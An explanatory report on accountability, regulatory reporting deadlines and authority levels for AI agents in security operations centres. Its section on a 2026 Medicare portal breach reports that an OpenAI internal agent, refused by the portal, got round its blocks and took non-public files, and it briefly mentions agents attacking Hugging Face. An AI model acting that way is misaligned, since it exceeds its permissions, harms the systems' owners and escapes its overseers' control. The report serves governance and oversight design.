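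Ghanem recommends that reviewers regularly work without AI and that their employers measure how many planted errors they catch on their own. A SOC could train new analysts in a similar way, by giving them old alerts with known outcomes, asking for a verdict with reasons, and only then showing them what the AI and an experienced colleague concluded. This would use paid time that could go to live alerts, so a SOC that bought AI mainly to cut costs would be tempted to skip it.

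## Who is accountable for a security decision

When an analyst approves a bad recommendation and the payroll system goes offline, the finance director can ask the analyst why, but has to find someone else to ask if software acted by itself. Software can generate an explanation, but it can't pay a fine, lose a job or testify in court, so a person or an organisation has to be accountable for what it does, and it is often unclear which one.

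### Four meanings of "responsible"

People use "responsible" to mean at least four things, which can belong to different parties. The table applies them to a shutdown of the payroll system.

| | What it means | Who, in the payroll example |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | Carrying out the action | The administrator who shuts the system down |
| Having authority | Being entitled to order the action | The executive who may shut down critical services |
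| Being accountable | Having to explain the decision and bear its consequences | The executive, and the board above them |
| Being legally liable | Owing a penalty or compensation | Usually the company, rarely an individual |

An analyst who shuts down payroll without asking has acted without authority. An executive who has that authority and orders the shutdown because of a false alarm must explain the decision to the board, but has probably broken no law. In the Capita case, the regulator fined the company, not the analysts who were slow to reach the alert.

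An AI agent can do the task and have the authority to do it, in the sense that the company has given its tools permission to act. But someone else has to be accountable and liable.

### The paper trail

In the older model, documents show who held each role. Nelson and colleagues recommend that an organisation's policies document every role in incident response, including those held by outside firms. During an incident, a named lead directs the work, and handlers sign their records and note the date and time.

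Physical and digital evidence needs a stricter record, called the chain of custody. Cichonski and colleagues want a log that identifies each item, for example by a laptop's serial number and network address, and lists where it was stored and everyone who handled it. Both people sign the log whenever the item changes hands. If the clerk's laptop goes from the analyst to a forensic specialist and then to the police, a court can use the log to check who had a chance to alter it.

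Managers use these records to oversee the response, and the team uses them in the review afterwards. Regulators may also want them, because without a record an outsider can't tell whether anyone took a particular step. At Capita, for example, the ICO could not establish whether anyone had checked how far the attack had spread.

Even a signed approval of an AI recommendation is weak evidence of a considered decision, since reviewers often accept a machine's mistakes.

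### Reporting deadlines

The law also makes organisations report serious incidents to the authorities. Four sets of rules show how much the starting point can vary:

- Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a disclosure form of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies
- NIS2, the EU's directive on network and information security
- DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act for financial firms
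- CIRCIA, the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022

| Rules | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | The company determines that an incident is material | 4 business days |
| NIS2, Article 23 | The organisation becomes aware of a significant incident | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notification |
| DORA and its technical standards | The firm classifies an incident as major | 4 hours, and no more than 24 hours after the firm became aware of the incident |
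| CIRCIA | The organisation reasonably believes that a covered incident has occurred | 72 hours |
| CIRCIA, ransom payments | The organisation pays | 24 hours |

Under the SEC's rule, a company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Because the deadline runs from that decision and not from the break-in, a company might delay disclosure by putting off the decision. The SEC therefore requires companies to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. When it adopted the rule in 2023, it said that a board committee deliberately putting off its meeting would be an example of such delay. The US Attorney General can postpone disclosure that would endanger national security or public safety.

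Under NIS2, an incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. A final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. Details differ between member states because each writes the directive into its own law. Financial firms follow DORA instead. If a firm classifies an incident as major only after the first 24 hours, it has four hours from that point to submit its first report. It must then submit a second report within 72 hours of the first, and a final one within a month of the second.

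The CIRCIA statute sets the deadlines, but they bind companies only once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version from October 2025 to May 2026. A company that may be covered should check the rule's current status before relying on these deadlines.

### Aware at 02:00 or at 09:00

All these laws predate software that investigates a breach and acts on it overnight. Suppose an AI agent identifies a breach at 02:00 on Tuesday, isolates a server and rates the incident as serious enough to report. A person first reads the case at 09:00 and immediately agrees. The table shows the deadline under each law, assuming that law applies to the organisation.

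| Duty | If the agent's verdict counts | If only the person's counts |
|---|---|---|
| DORA, first notification | Tuesday 06:00 | Tuesday 13:00 |
| NIS2, early warning | Wednesday 02:00 | Wednesday 09:00 |
| CIRCIA, incident report | Friday 02:00 | Friday 09:00 |

If the agent's 02:00 verdict counts, a bank's DORA reporting deadline would pass three hours before anyone read the case. The SEC's four-day deadline would not start running at 02:00 or when someone read the case, unless the company had let the agent decide whether an incident is material to investors. But the 02:00 verdict might count as discovery of the incident, and the company must then decide without unreasonable delay whether the incident is material.

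No regulator appears to have said which time counts, and the closest guidance is about people. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, considers an organisation aware of a personal data breach once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that one has occurred. It allows a short investigation first. In its 2024 proposal, CISA expected technical experts, not executives, to complete the preliminary analysis behind a "reasonable belief" within hours. An organisation therefore can't wait for its chief executive to be available, but neither text addresses whether software can make the judgement instead of a person.

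The best argument for counting from 02:00 is that the company trusted the verdict enough to cut off a server, so it would be odd for it to claim afterwards that the verdict was too uncertain to count as knowledge. Counting from 09:00 would also reward a company for having nobody on duty.

On the other side, "aware" and "believes" usually describe people, and nobody treats an automatic SIEM alert as awareness. An agent's verdict may also be wrong, and regulators have little use for thousands of reports that no person has checked.

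US health privacy rules suggest a compromise. They treat a breach as discovered on the first day that a member of staff or an agent of the organisation knew of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. "Agent" here means someone who legally acts for the organisation, not an AI agent. Under such a test, the question would be whether a diligent company would have had someone read the case before 09:00, so it wouldn't matter whether the software was aware of anything. For a confirmed breach of an important server, a diligent company probably would have had someone read it by then.

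Until a regulator decides, the cautious policy is to count from 02:00 and have the software wake someone when an incident might be reportable. Most automatic containments affect a single laptop and would not be reportable, so the software need not wake someone for each one.

### What individuals have been punished for

Two US cases have shaped security chiefs' fears about personal liability. The first concerned Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer. In November 2016 intruders told him they had taken data on what turned out to be about 57 million users and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was already investigating an earlier Uber breach, and Sullivan had recently testified to the agency. His team paid the intruders $100,000 through a programme meant to reward people who report security flaws. The intruders also signed agreements that falsely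 stated they had taken no data. The FTC learned of the breach only a year later, when Uber was under new management.

In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025. He was punished for hiding the breach, not for failing to prevent it or for choosing a poor way to contain it.

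By contrast, the second case, against SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, ended without any court finding Brown liable. SolarWinds makes network management software, and in 2020 it emerged that intruders linked to Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in one of its updates. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the claims, including those about what SolarWinds disclosed after the attack. He let the SEC pursue a fraud claim about a security statement on the company's website, which allegedly described better practices than SolarWinds had. In November 2025 the SEC dropped the rest of the case and cannot bring it again.

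Both cases were about what people told outsiders, and neither decided whether an analyst or manager is liable for an honest mistake during an incident. They do suggest a risk for companies that use AI-native defence. Some customers of Microsoft's attack disruption may wrongly believe that a person approves every containment, and a company that told investors so would be making a false statement about its security. That wouldn't be fraud if the company had honestly misunderstood the product, but an executive who had read the documentation would have trouble claiming that.

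### When nobody approved the action

Suppose software isolates the payroll server at 02:20 because of a false alarm, and nobody approved the isolation. The company can look for someone accountable in three places.

One candidate for accountability is whoever set the software's limits. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking AI agents by what they are permitted to do rather than what they are capable of. At the third of its five levels, agents act under supervision. At the fourth, people set goals and limits beforehand and don't approve individual actions, so failures come more often from bad design than from mistakes in carrying it out. At the fifth, people set only policies, and failures reflect gaps in governance. AI-native defence, as defined here, mostly belongs at the fourth level. On this view, accountability in the payroll server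 case lies with whoever left the server off the exclusion list.

The executive who accepted the risk can also be accountable. Zheng and colleagues argue that an agent should have no more autonomy than the organisation is prepared to be accountable for. Someone senior has to accept that accountability, and EU law also places responsibility on senior management. NIS2 requires an organisation's management body to approve and oversee its security measures, and allows members of that body to be held liable for infringements. DORA gives a financial firm's management body ultimate responsibility for the firm's technology risks.

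Zheng and colleagues, who work for the oil company ExxonMobil, demonstrate the scheme on an agent that handles data, not on a security tool. The scheme is a sensible way to divide responsibility inside a company, but it isn't evidence that a court would divide it the same way. It also assumes that someone in the company chose the limits, whereas with Microsoft's attack disruption the customer may have chosen only the exclusions.

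A vendor's contract may give it part of the responsibility, but can't shift all of it. Under DORA, a financial firm that uses an outside technology provider remains fully responsible for obeying the law, and a firm that pays someone else to file its incident reports is still responsible for those reports.

Compensation is a separate matter, and contracts often cap it far below the harm. After CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024, Delta Air Lines said it had lost about $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers said its contract limited any liability to less than $10 million. Delta sued, and in May 2025 a judge in the US state of Georgia allowed much of the case to proceed, including a claim of gross negligence, to which liability caps often don't apply. Until courts settle more such cases, a customer should assume it will bear most of the cost of a vendor's mistake.

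### The moral crumple zone

In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a nearby person who had little control over it. She compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because taking the blame protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 2009 Air France crash, in which the pilots lost control after the autopilot disconnected. They received much of the blame, although years of relying on autopilot had given them little practice at flying manually in such conditions.

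An analyst who supervises automatic containment could easily end up in this position. In an earlier example, software made 2,000 containments a day. On an eight-hour shift, one analyst would oversee about 667 of them, or one every 43 seconds. The log would accurately record that the analyst was on duty when the software isolated the payroll server and did not cancel the action. An investigator could learn almost nothing from that record about whether the analyst could have known to cancel it.

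The person closest to a failure is sometimes at fault, even when their employer is too. In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Federal investigators mainly blamed the driver's inattention, but they also found that Uber's safety practices were inadequate and that it did too little to guard against bored, complacent drivers.

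To judge an analyst fairly, a company should ask whether the analyst had the information to spot the error, enough time to act on it, and the authority and tools to stop the software. If any of these was missing, whoever designed the job is mainly at fault. A company that calls its analysts the safeguard has effectively promised to give them all of these.

### Whether the EU's AI Act requires oversight

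Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI. It requires that the people overseeing certain systems be able to understand the systems' limits, guard against automation bias, override the output and stop the system. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so a human on the loop could satisfy it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

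These duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and most security tools are probably not among them. The Act lists safety components in critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, as high-risk. However, recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. A tool intended solely for cybersecurity would therefore probably fall outside this category, even if it can disconnect a power company's control server.

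A recital helps courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, and the word "solely" is open to some interpretation. A product that detects intruders and also controls a plant's emergency shutdown is not solely for cybersecurity. A tool that monitors employees to find insider threats could also be high-risk, because the list covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. An agent that only triages alerts and isolates laptops would normally fall outside the high-risk category.

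Even the systems that do qualify have more time, because amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027. Fatouros and colleagues present the approval steps in their proposed system for banks as implementing Article 14. Those steps may be good design, but Article 14 probably wouldn't require them for a tool that only does cybersecurity.

### The Medicare breach

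The reporting laws above require the organisation that suffers an incident to report it. In June 2026 a company's software broke into an Australian agency's systems, and the agency didn't notice. The company discovered the break-in later.

OpenAI asked an internal AI agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute, then turned to Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. When the portal refused some requests, the agent found a way around the blocks, according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.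 It retrieved both public and non-public files.

| 2026, eastern Australian time | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 04:00 to 05:00 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive meets Australia's deputy prime minister and doesn't mention it | 74 |
| 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
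| 11 September, 14:12 | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and reports it to the national cyber security centre | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |

Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report that relays the Guardian's coverage, is the source for the 1 September entry. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* is the source for the report to the cyber security centre. The 84 days in that title run from 18 June, the US date of the breach.

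The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and that the information it accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and said the agent's visits to three other government sites appeared normal. However, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for unauthorised access to "websites", which suggests that the agent may have accessed more than one without authorisation.

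OpenAI apparently didn't notice what its agent had done for the first 54 of the 83 days before the email. It found the incident while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, a search it began after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. It then knew for 29 days without telling anyone in the Australian government. None of the four laws described earlier would have started a reporting period for OpenAI on 12 August simply because its software had entered someone else's system. The agency could not report an incident it didn't know about. According to *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a report in the Czech trade magazine Computertrends, AI companies can currently choose whether to disclose such incidents.

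The email was easy to overlook. OpenAI sent it to an address for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day and which also attracted hoaxes. It presented the matter as a "security vulnerability", though it went on to say that a model had read internal files and created a test file on the server. Staff then spent several days, including a weekend, checking whether the vulnerability was real. If the email had opened with "our software broke into your server on 19 June", it would have been clear from the first line that this was an incident report, and it might have reached the agency's round-the-clock SOC sooner.

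Services Australia shares the blame. It took 35 and a half hours to open the email, so a 24-hour deadline counted from delivery would have expired before anyone read it, much as in the 02:00 example. The agency also failed to detect the intrusion, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Auditors had already found in 2024 that the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents were only "partly effective", as reported in GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). The agency agreed to 10 recommendations from that audit, according to ANAO, the national audit office.

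So far nobody has faced a penalty. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing that the company should have informed those affected much earlier. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a page on the news aggregator HeadTopics, says that the agent broke no current law and that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. There may still have been an offence, but one that requires intent is hard to apply when no person chose to break in.

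### Australia's planned remedies

In November 2026 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the recommendation on reporting as telling the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which is weaker than the mandate in the headline of The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no new duty and sets no start date. Albanese has said that national standards due by the end of 2026 would require proper notification, and the government plans legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a reporting law.

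Unlike the laws described earlier, such a law would put a duty on the company whose AI caused the incident. It would face the same problem of deciding when a company is aware of an incident. OpenAI's logs held evidence of the breach from 19 June, but its security team documented it only in August. If the reporting deadline depends on when someone reads the logs, a company has a reason not to read them. According to HeadTopics, companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, which would partly offset that incentive.

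The government is also considering a criminal offence of "failure to prevent". Australia has had one for foreign bribery since 2024. If an employee or other associate pays a bribe to benefit a company, the company is guilty unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors don't need to find an executive who approved the payment. A similar offence for AI could apply where no person approved an agent's action, and would make the company prove that its controls were adequate. Its effect would depend largely on what counts as adequate, because a lenient standard would excuse almost any company and a strict one would punish companies for incidents they could not have foreseen.

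### What a record of an AI decision needs

A company that has to defend its controls, or explain why its software isolated the payroll server, needs more than a list of actions. Fatouros and colleagues propose logging every input, document the agents retrieve, tool call and confidence score. Their log is append-only, so the system can add entries but not change old ones. This covers what the software did, but an investigator also needs to know who allowed it and what people could have done about it. The table shows a fuller record, with invented entries for the break-in to the payroll clerk's account.

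| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The evidence as the software received it | The login alert from 02:16 and the laptop's log, each with its source and time zone |
| The exact system | Model version, instructions, available tools and permissions that night |
| Every step in order | Six queries with their raw results, including one that returned nothing |
| The conclusion | Malicious, 97% confidence |
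| The authority to act | A rule that lets the agent isolate ordinary laptops above 90% confidence, which the head of security approved on 3 March |
| The action and its result | Laptop isolated at 02:19, confirmed by the endpoint tool |
| Human involvement | Message sent to the incident lead at 02:20 and opened at 02:31, with an option to release the laptop |
| The outcome | A person confirmed the intrusion at 10:40, and the clerk had a rebuilt laptop on Thursday |

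The entry on authority matters most when nobody approved the action, because it links the action to a person. The entry on human involvement helps protect that night's lead from unfair blame by showing that they learned of the isolation only after it had happened, and how long they took to open the message. It also gives the two times a regulator would need to decide when the company became aware.

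The agent's account of its reasoning can go into the record if it is labelled as generated text, but it can't replace the raw results. The exact model version matters because investigators may want to give the same model the same evidence and see whether it reaches the same verdict. One rerun proves little because the output can vary, and investigators can't run the test if the vendor has since replaced the model.

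The agent should not be able to edit its own log, and neither should an intruder who takes control of the agent. Storing the log on a separate system helps, as does recording a digital fingerprint of each file, which will no longer match if someone alters the file. Fatouros and colleagues describe their forensic agent's output as admissible "by construction", but courts decide what evidence to admit, and no court has yet considered this design.

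Records also have to be kept long enough to cover the whole intrusion. The AI Act will require organisations to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. That minimum would cover the median espionage intrusion in Mandiant's figures, which lasted 122 days, but not those that lasted nearly 400. Complete records of every query take up storage and may contain employees' personal data, so a company might keep them only for cases where the software acted or closed a serious alert.

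The vendor may hold much of this information. A customer can usually see what a product did, but not necessarily the model version or the evidence behind a verdict. The contract should give the customer a right to those records, since the vendor has little reason to volunteer them during a dispute over who pays.

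## Setting limits on what automated defence may do alone

The sample record for the payroll break-in cites a rule that lets the agent isolate ordinary laptops when it is more than 90% confident. A company needs many such rules, because an agent that can safely isolate a laptop should not automatically be allowed to shut down payroll. Most recent proposals therefore grant authority separately for each type of action instead of to the system as a whole.

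### Levels of automation

The idea is older than AI agents. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The Companion, for example, did nearly all the gathering and much of the analysis, and it suggested actions but carried out none.

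The choice of action is rated on a ten-point scale, which Sheridan and Verplank first drew up in 1978 for undersea robots. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves (a human in the loop), and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts (a human on the loop). At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it decides and acts without involving the person.

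The scale describes how much the computer does, but a company also needs a way to choose a level for each action.

### Ghanem's levels and criteria

Ghanem reduces the scale to five levels.

| Level | Name | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Manual | A person, perhaps using information from software |
| L1 | Advisory | A person, after software proposes an action |
| L2 | Approved | Software, after a person approves that particular action |
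| L3 | Bounded | Software, within preset limits, while a person can stop it and later checks a sample |
| L4 | Full | Software, and people find out afterwards or not at all |

Five properties of an action determine the highest level it may have:

- Consequence: how much harm the action does if it is wrong
- Reversibility: whether staff can undo it, and how quickly
- Time-criticality: whether the decision has to come sooner than a competent person could review it
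- Verifiability: whether something independent of the acting model, such as a fixed test, can check it
- Adversarial exposure: whether an attacker can shape the information behind the action, or whether the action changes the defence itself

An action qualifies for L4 only if it does little harm, software can undo it quickly, there is an independent check, and attackers have little influence over it. An action that fails one of these conditions drops to L3. An action that cannot wait for a person can also run at L3 if it is reversible or verifiable. L2 is for actions that are harmful or hard to undo, when there is time for a proper review. Software may only advise when there is no independent check and the harm or exposure is high. People always decide whether to change these limits, retrain or replace a model, or disable a security control.

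Ghanem considers reversibility the most important of the five. He lets each company define "high" and "low", so two companies could apply his rule to the same action and reach different levels.

The rule does not cover urgent actions that are harmful, hard to undo and impossible to check, because they fail the test for L3 and leave no time for the review that L2 requires. Ghanem accepts this and says the machine should not be able to take such actions. The act-or-wait rule would allow them if the probability of a real attack were high enough. But an attacker may have shaped the evidence behind that probability, so Ghanem's answer is the safer default until a company has good reason to trust its probability estimates.

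### Accountability and tiers

Zheng and colleagues set an agent's highest possible level of autonomy by what it is technically able to do. Reviewers then lower the level until the organisation is willing to accept the risk. If even the lowest level is too risky, the agent needs a redesign. Zheng and colleagues hold two of ExxonMobil's systems one level below their technical ability. One can find and repair gaps in drilling data by itself, but works under supervision because a bad repair could corrupt other data. The other could carry out tasks for oil-field engineers but only advises them, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

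Ghanem looks mainly at the action, whereas Zheng and colleagues also look at the organisation around it. Both matter at night, when there may be no staff working. L3 requires a person who can stop the software, so a company that runs an L3 agent with nobody on duty is in practice running it at L4.

CyberAId, a system that Fatouros and colleagues propose for banks, has three tiers. In Tier 1, agents take reversible measures alone. In Tier 2, which covers ambiguous cases, they escalate if their confidence falls below a threshold. Tier 3 covers severe, hard-to-reverse actions, which need approval. Three tiers are easier to remember than five levels and five criteria, but Tier 2 works only if the confidence scores are accurate.

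The same level number can mean different things in different schemes. At level 3 of *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025), agents act alone and call analysts only in exceptional cases, yet the scheme labels this "human-in-the-loop". *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also has five levels, but at its highest level an agent may pass some of its authority to other agents, a possibility the other schemes leave out. A buyer will learn more by asking which actions the software can take without approval than by asking for its level.

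### What has been tried in operation

None of the three main proposals has results from a working SOC. Ghanem's is conceptual, and CyberAId's planned trials in four financial settings have not yet taken place. Zheng and colleagues describe systems in real use, but these are not used for security, and the paper gives no error rates.

The closest operational results are in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), which describes AI agents that repair faults in a large cloud provider's network. The agents gain authority through five levels as their record improves. Malik, who works on Microsoft's Azure network, reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of well-understood faults without a person, and that fewer than 5% of their repairs are unnecessary. He reports no harm that customers noticed. But he doesn't say how many repairs these percentages cover, and the agents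 deal with network faults rather than attackers, who may try to deceive them.

Few published systems can make changes themselves, even outside security. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines 22 systems that use language models to help run online services. Fourteen only advise, six investigate without changing anything, and two can make changes. Neither of the two has been shown in a controlled comparison to improve results in production.

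Microsoft's attack disruption system acts in live networks, using a short list of permitted actions. Microsoft publishes the system's precision, but that doesn't show whether a different list would have been safer. No study appears to have compared two ways of setting limits in a working SOC, so the case for any of these schemes still rests on argument.

### Six actions

The following assignments apply Ghanem's levels to the payroll company, which here also runs a payment service. Other companies could reasonably choose differently.

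| Action | Highest level | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine a file | L3 | No system files, and a cap on the number of machines |
| Isolate a laptop | L3 | Ordinary laptops only, with a tested way to release them |
| Disable an executive's account | L2 | The incident lead approves |
| Revoke all login sessions | L3 for one user, L2 for the whole company | The incident lead approves the company-wide version |
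| Shut down a payment service | L2 | An executive approves |
| Patch production software | L3 with fixed tests and automatic rollback, otherwise L2 | A small group of machines gets the patch first |

Quarantining a file belongs at L3 rather than L4, even though antivirus programs have done it unattended for decades. An attacker may have written the file, so adversarial exposure is not low. The DigiCert case shows that one bad detection can remove the same harmless file from many machines. L3 adds a way to stop the software and a check on a sample of its actions, with little added burden.

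An administrator can re-enable an executive's account in a minute, but the executive may need it during that minute to release the payroll or answer the agent's own request for approval. An attacker might even trigger the lockout with a burst of failed logins, to remove a decision-maker before the real attack. Waiting for a person to approve the lockout is also risky, because an intruder with an executive's account can order fraudulent payments. A sensible compromise is to let the agent end the account's sessions and require a new sign-in with a second factor, such as a code from the executive's phone. This keeps out an intruder who has only the password, and the lead can then decide whether to disable the account.

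*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a SOC agent that may take only reversible measures on its own, and it counts cutting off a live session as reversible. Nobody can restore a cancelled session, but a single user can sign in again and lose only a few minutes. Cancelling everyone's sessions is more disruptive, because automated jobs that rely on stored sign-ins may stop and the help desk may get hundreds of calls. In the Entra lockouts, cancelling tokens as a precaution also set off false alerts that blocked accounts.

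Shutting down a payment service is only partly reversible, because restarting it does not recover the lost sales. While the agent waits for an executive, it can take smaller steps, such as holding transfers to accounts the company has never paid before. The executive could also approve a shutdown in advance for one narrow case, such as when these transfers exceed a set total within ten minutes. The executive would still have made the decision, and a fixed check on the payment ledger would provide the independent verification that L3 requires.

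Rolling back a patch restores the old program but not necessarily the data the new version changed. A patch that alters stored data should therefore stay at L2 even if it passes its tests. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the agent can block the requests that trigger it while a person reviews the patch.

Automated agents should never be allowed to take some actions. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) scores each proposed action on factors such as the number of systems it affects and the sensitivity of their data, and requires stricter checks as the score rises. But it bars agents outright from deleting audit logs.

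A company also has to enforce its limits outside the model. Sasha Slankamenac of the technology company Dariel told the South African trade site IT-Online that an agent will "probably" obey a written instruction not to disable privileged accounts. If the limit matters, he says, the agent should not have permission to disable those accounts without a built-in approval step.

### Widening and withdrawing authority

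Malik promotes an agent only if it meets a threshold on every measure for a minimum period. The measures are speed and four rates. Any one rate can mislead, so a company should read them together.

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Incidents the agent resolved correctly without help | It rises in a month of easy cases |
| False-positive rate | Actions that were unnecessary or wrong | It looks low if nobody investigates afterwards |
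| Rollback rate | Actions that software had to undo | It looks low if the software doesn't notice a bad result |
| Override rate | Agent decisions that people reversed | It falls when reviewers stop checking |

The figures should cover one type of action at one level of authority. An agent's 5,000 correct file quarantines are weak evidence that it can make good decisions about a server. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends widening authority one level at a time for each type of action. It also recommends recording proposals that nobody carried out, because a record of completed actions leaves out the bad proposals that reviewers rejected.

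Withdrawal can be faster. In Malik's system, too many failures with one type of fault automatically lower the agent's authority for that type, and a general rise in failures can return the whole system to only giving advice. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for AI programming agents, also reduces authority automatically when a measure passes its threshold, for example after a model upgrade. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) gives an example in which a claim of reliability expires after one month, or sooner if anyone makes a material change to the model, its tools or its controls. For any of this to work, a SOC would need to know when its vendor updates the model.

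Malik describes promotion as automatic too, whereas Ghanem wants a named person to approve every increase in the agent's authority. Ghanem's position suits security better. If a script increases that authority, nobody has accepted the added risk, and the company will again have to look for someone accountable after the next mistake. Withdrawing authority automatically doesn't have this problem, though it can slow the response to a real attack.

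### How many clean actions are enough

Suppose reviewers check N actions and find no errors. If the true error rate is ε, the probability of this result is (1 − ε)^N. The highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would give a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − ε)^N = 0.05, so ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

For 3,000 actions, ε is just under 0.1%. ε is approximately 3 ÷ N, which is known as the rule of three. The table also gives the review time, assuming 20 minutes per action.

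| Actions reviewed, no errors | Error rate could still be as high as | Review time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 3 hours |
| 59 | 5% | 20 hours |
| 299 | 1% | 100 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 hours |

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) points out that ten actions without a failure prove little, because an agent with a 25% failure rate could produce the same record as a flawless one. A team of ten, each working six productive hours a day, would need about 17 working days to review 3,000 actions. A company that isolates ten laptops a week would need almost six years to collect that many cases, and the vendor would have replaced the model long before then.

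A looser standard can be checked with far fewer actions. Slankamenac suggests that leaders might accept a false positive rate of one or two percent of an agent's actions for processes that can tolerate interruption. About 150 actions without an error are enough to support an error rate below 2%. But even at an error rate of 0.1%, an agent that takes 2,000 actions a day would make about 730 mistakes a year.

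One mistake in 3,000 actions raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 0.16%. The company would then need to reach roughly 4,700 actions in total, with no further mistakes, to bring the limit back to 0.1%.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every error. In the worked example, the reviewer caught only 40% of the machine's errors. At that rate, 3,000 apparently clean actions would support an upper limit on the error rate of only about 0.25%. Reviewers therefore need to investigate before seeing the agent's verdict. They should also judge the agent's original proposals, because if a person has already rejected the bad ones, a clean record partly reflects that person's judgement.

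The actions must also be a random sample of separate decisions. If one faulty detection triggers 3,000 isolations, reviewing them all tests only one decision. The limit applies only while conditions stay the same. A new model, a change to the network or a new method of attack can make the old record a poor guide. Attackers have a reason to cause such changes, so a clean record is less reassuring in security than in, say, router repair.

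Some actions are too rare for a company to learn the agent's error rate from experience, such as shutting down its payment service once every two years. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* says that even a spotless local record doesn't justify wider autonomy for such actions. The company can rehearse the shutdown in a simulation, but should still require human approval for it.

### Escalation when the agent acts first

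In the older procedure, an analyst escalated an alert because someone else had to decide what to do. An agent authorised to act alone needs different instructions, because it can often act before escalating. The table gives one possible set of instructions for the payroll company.

| What the agent encounters | Whom it contacts | What it does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| An action that needs approval | The approver and a deputy, simultaneously | Takes smaller steps within its limits |
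| Conflicting evidence or an unfamiliar kind of case | The analyst on duty | Gathers more evidence |
| Its hourly limit for a type of action | The incident lead | Stops taking that type of action |
| A containment measure that didn't work | The incident lead | Repeats it once, but tries nothing stronger |
| Missing logs, or instructions hidden in the data it reads | The incident lead | Stops acting and only advises |
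| A possible reporting duty | The incident lead and the legal department | Continues containment |

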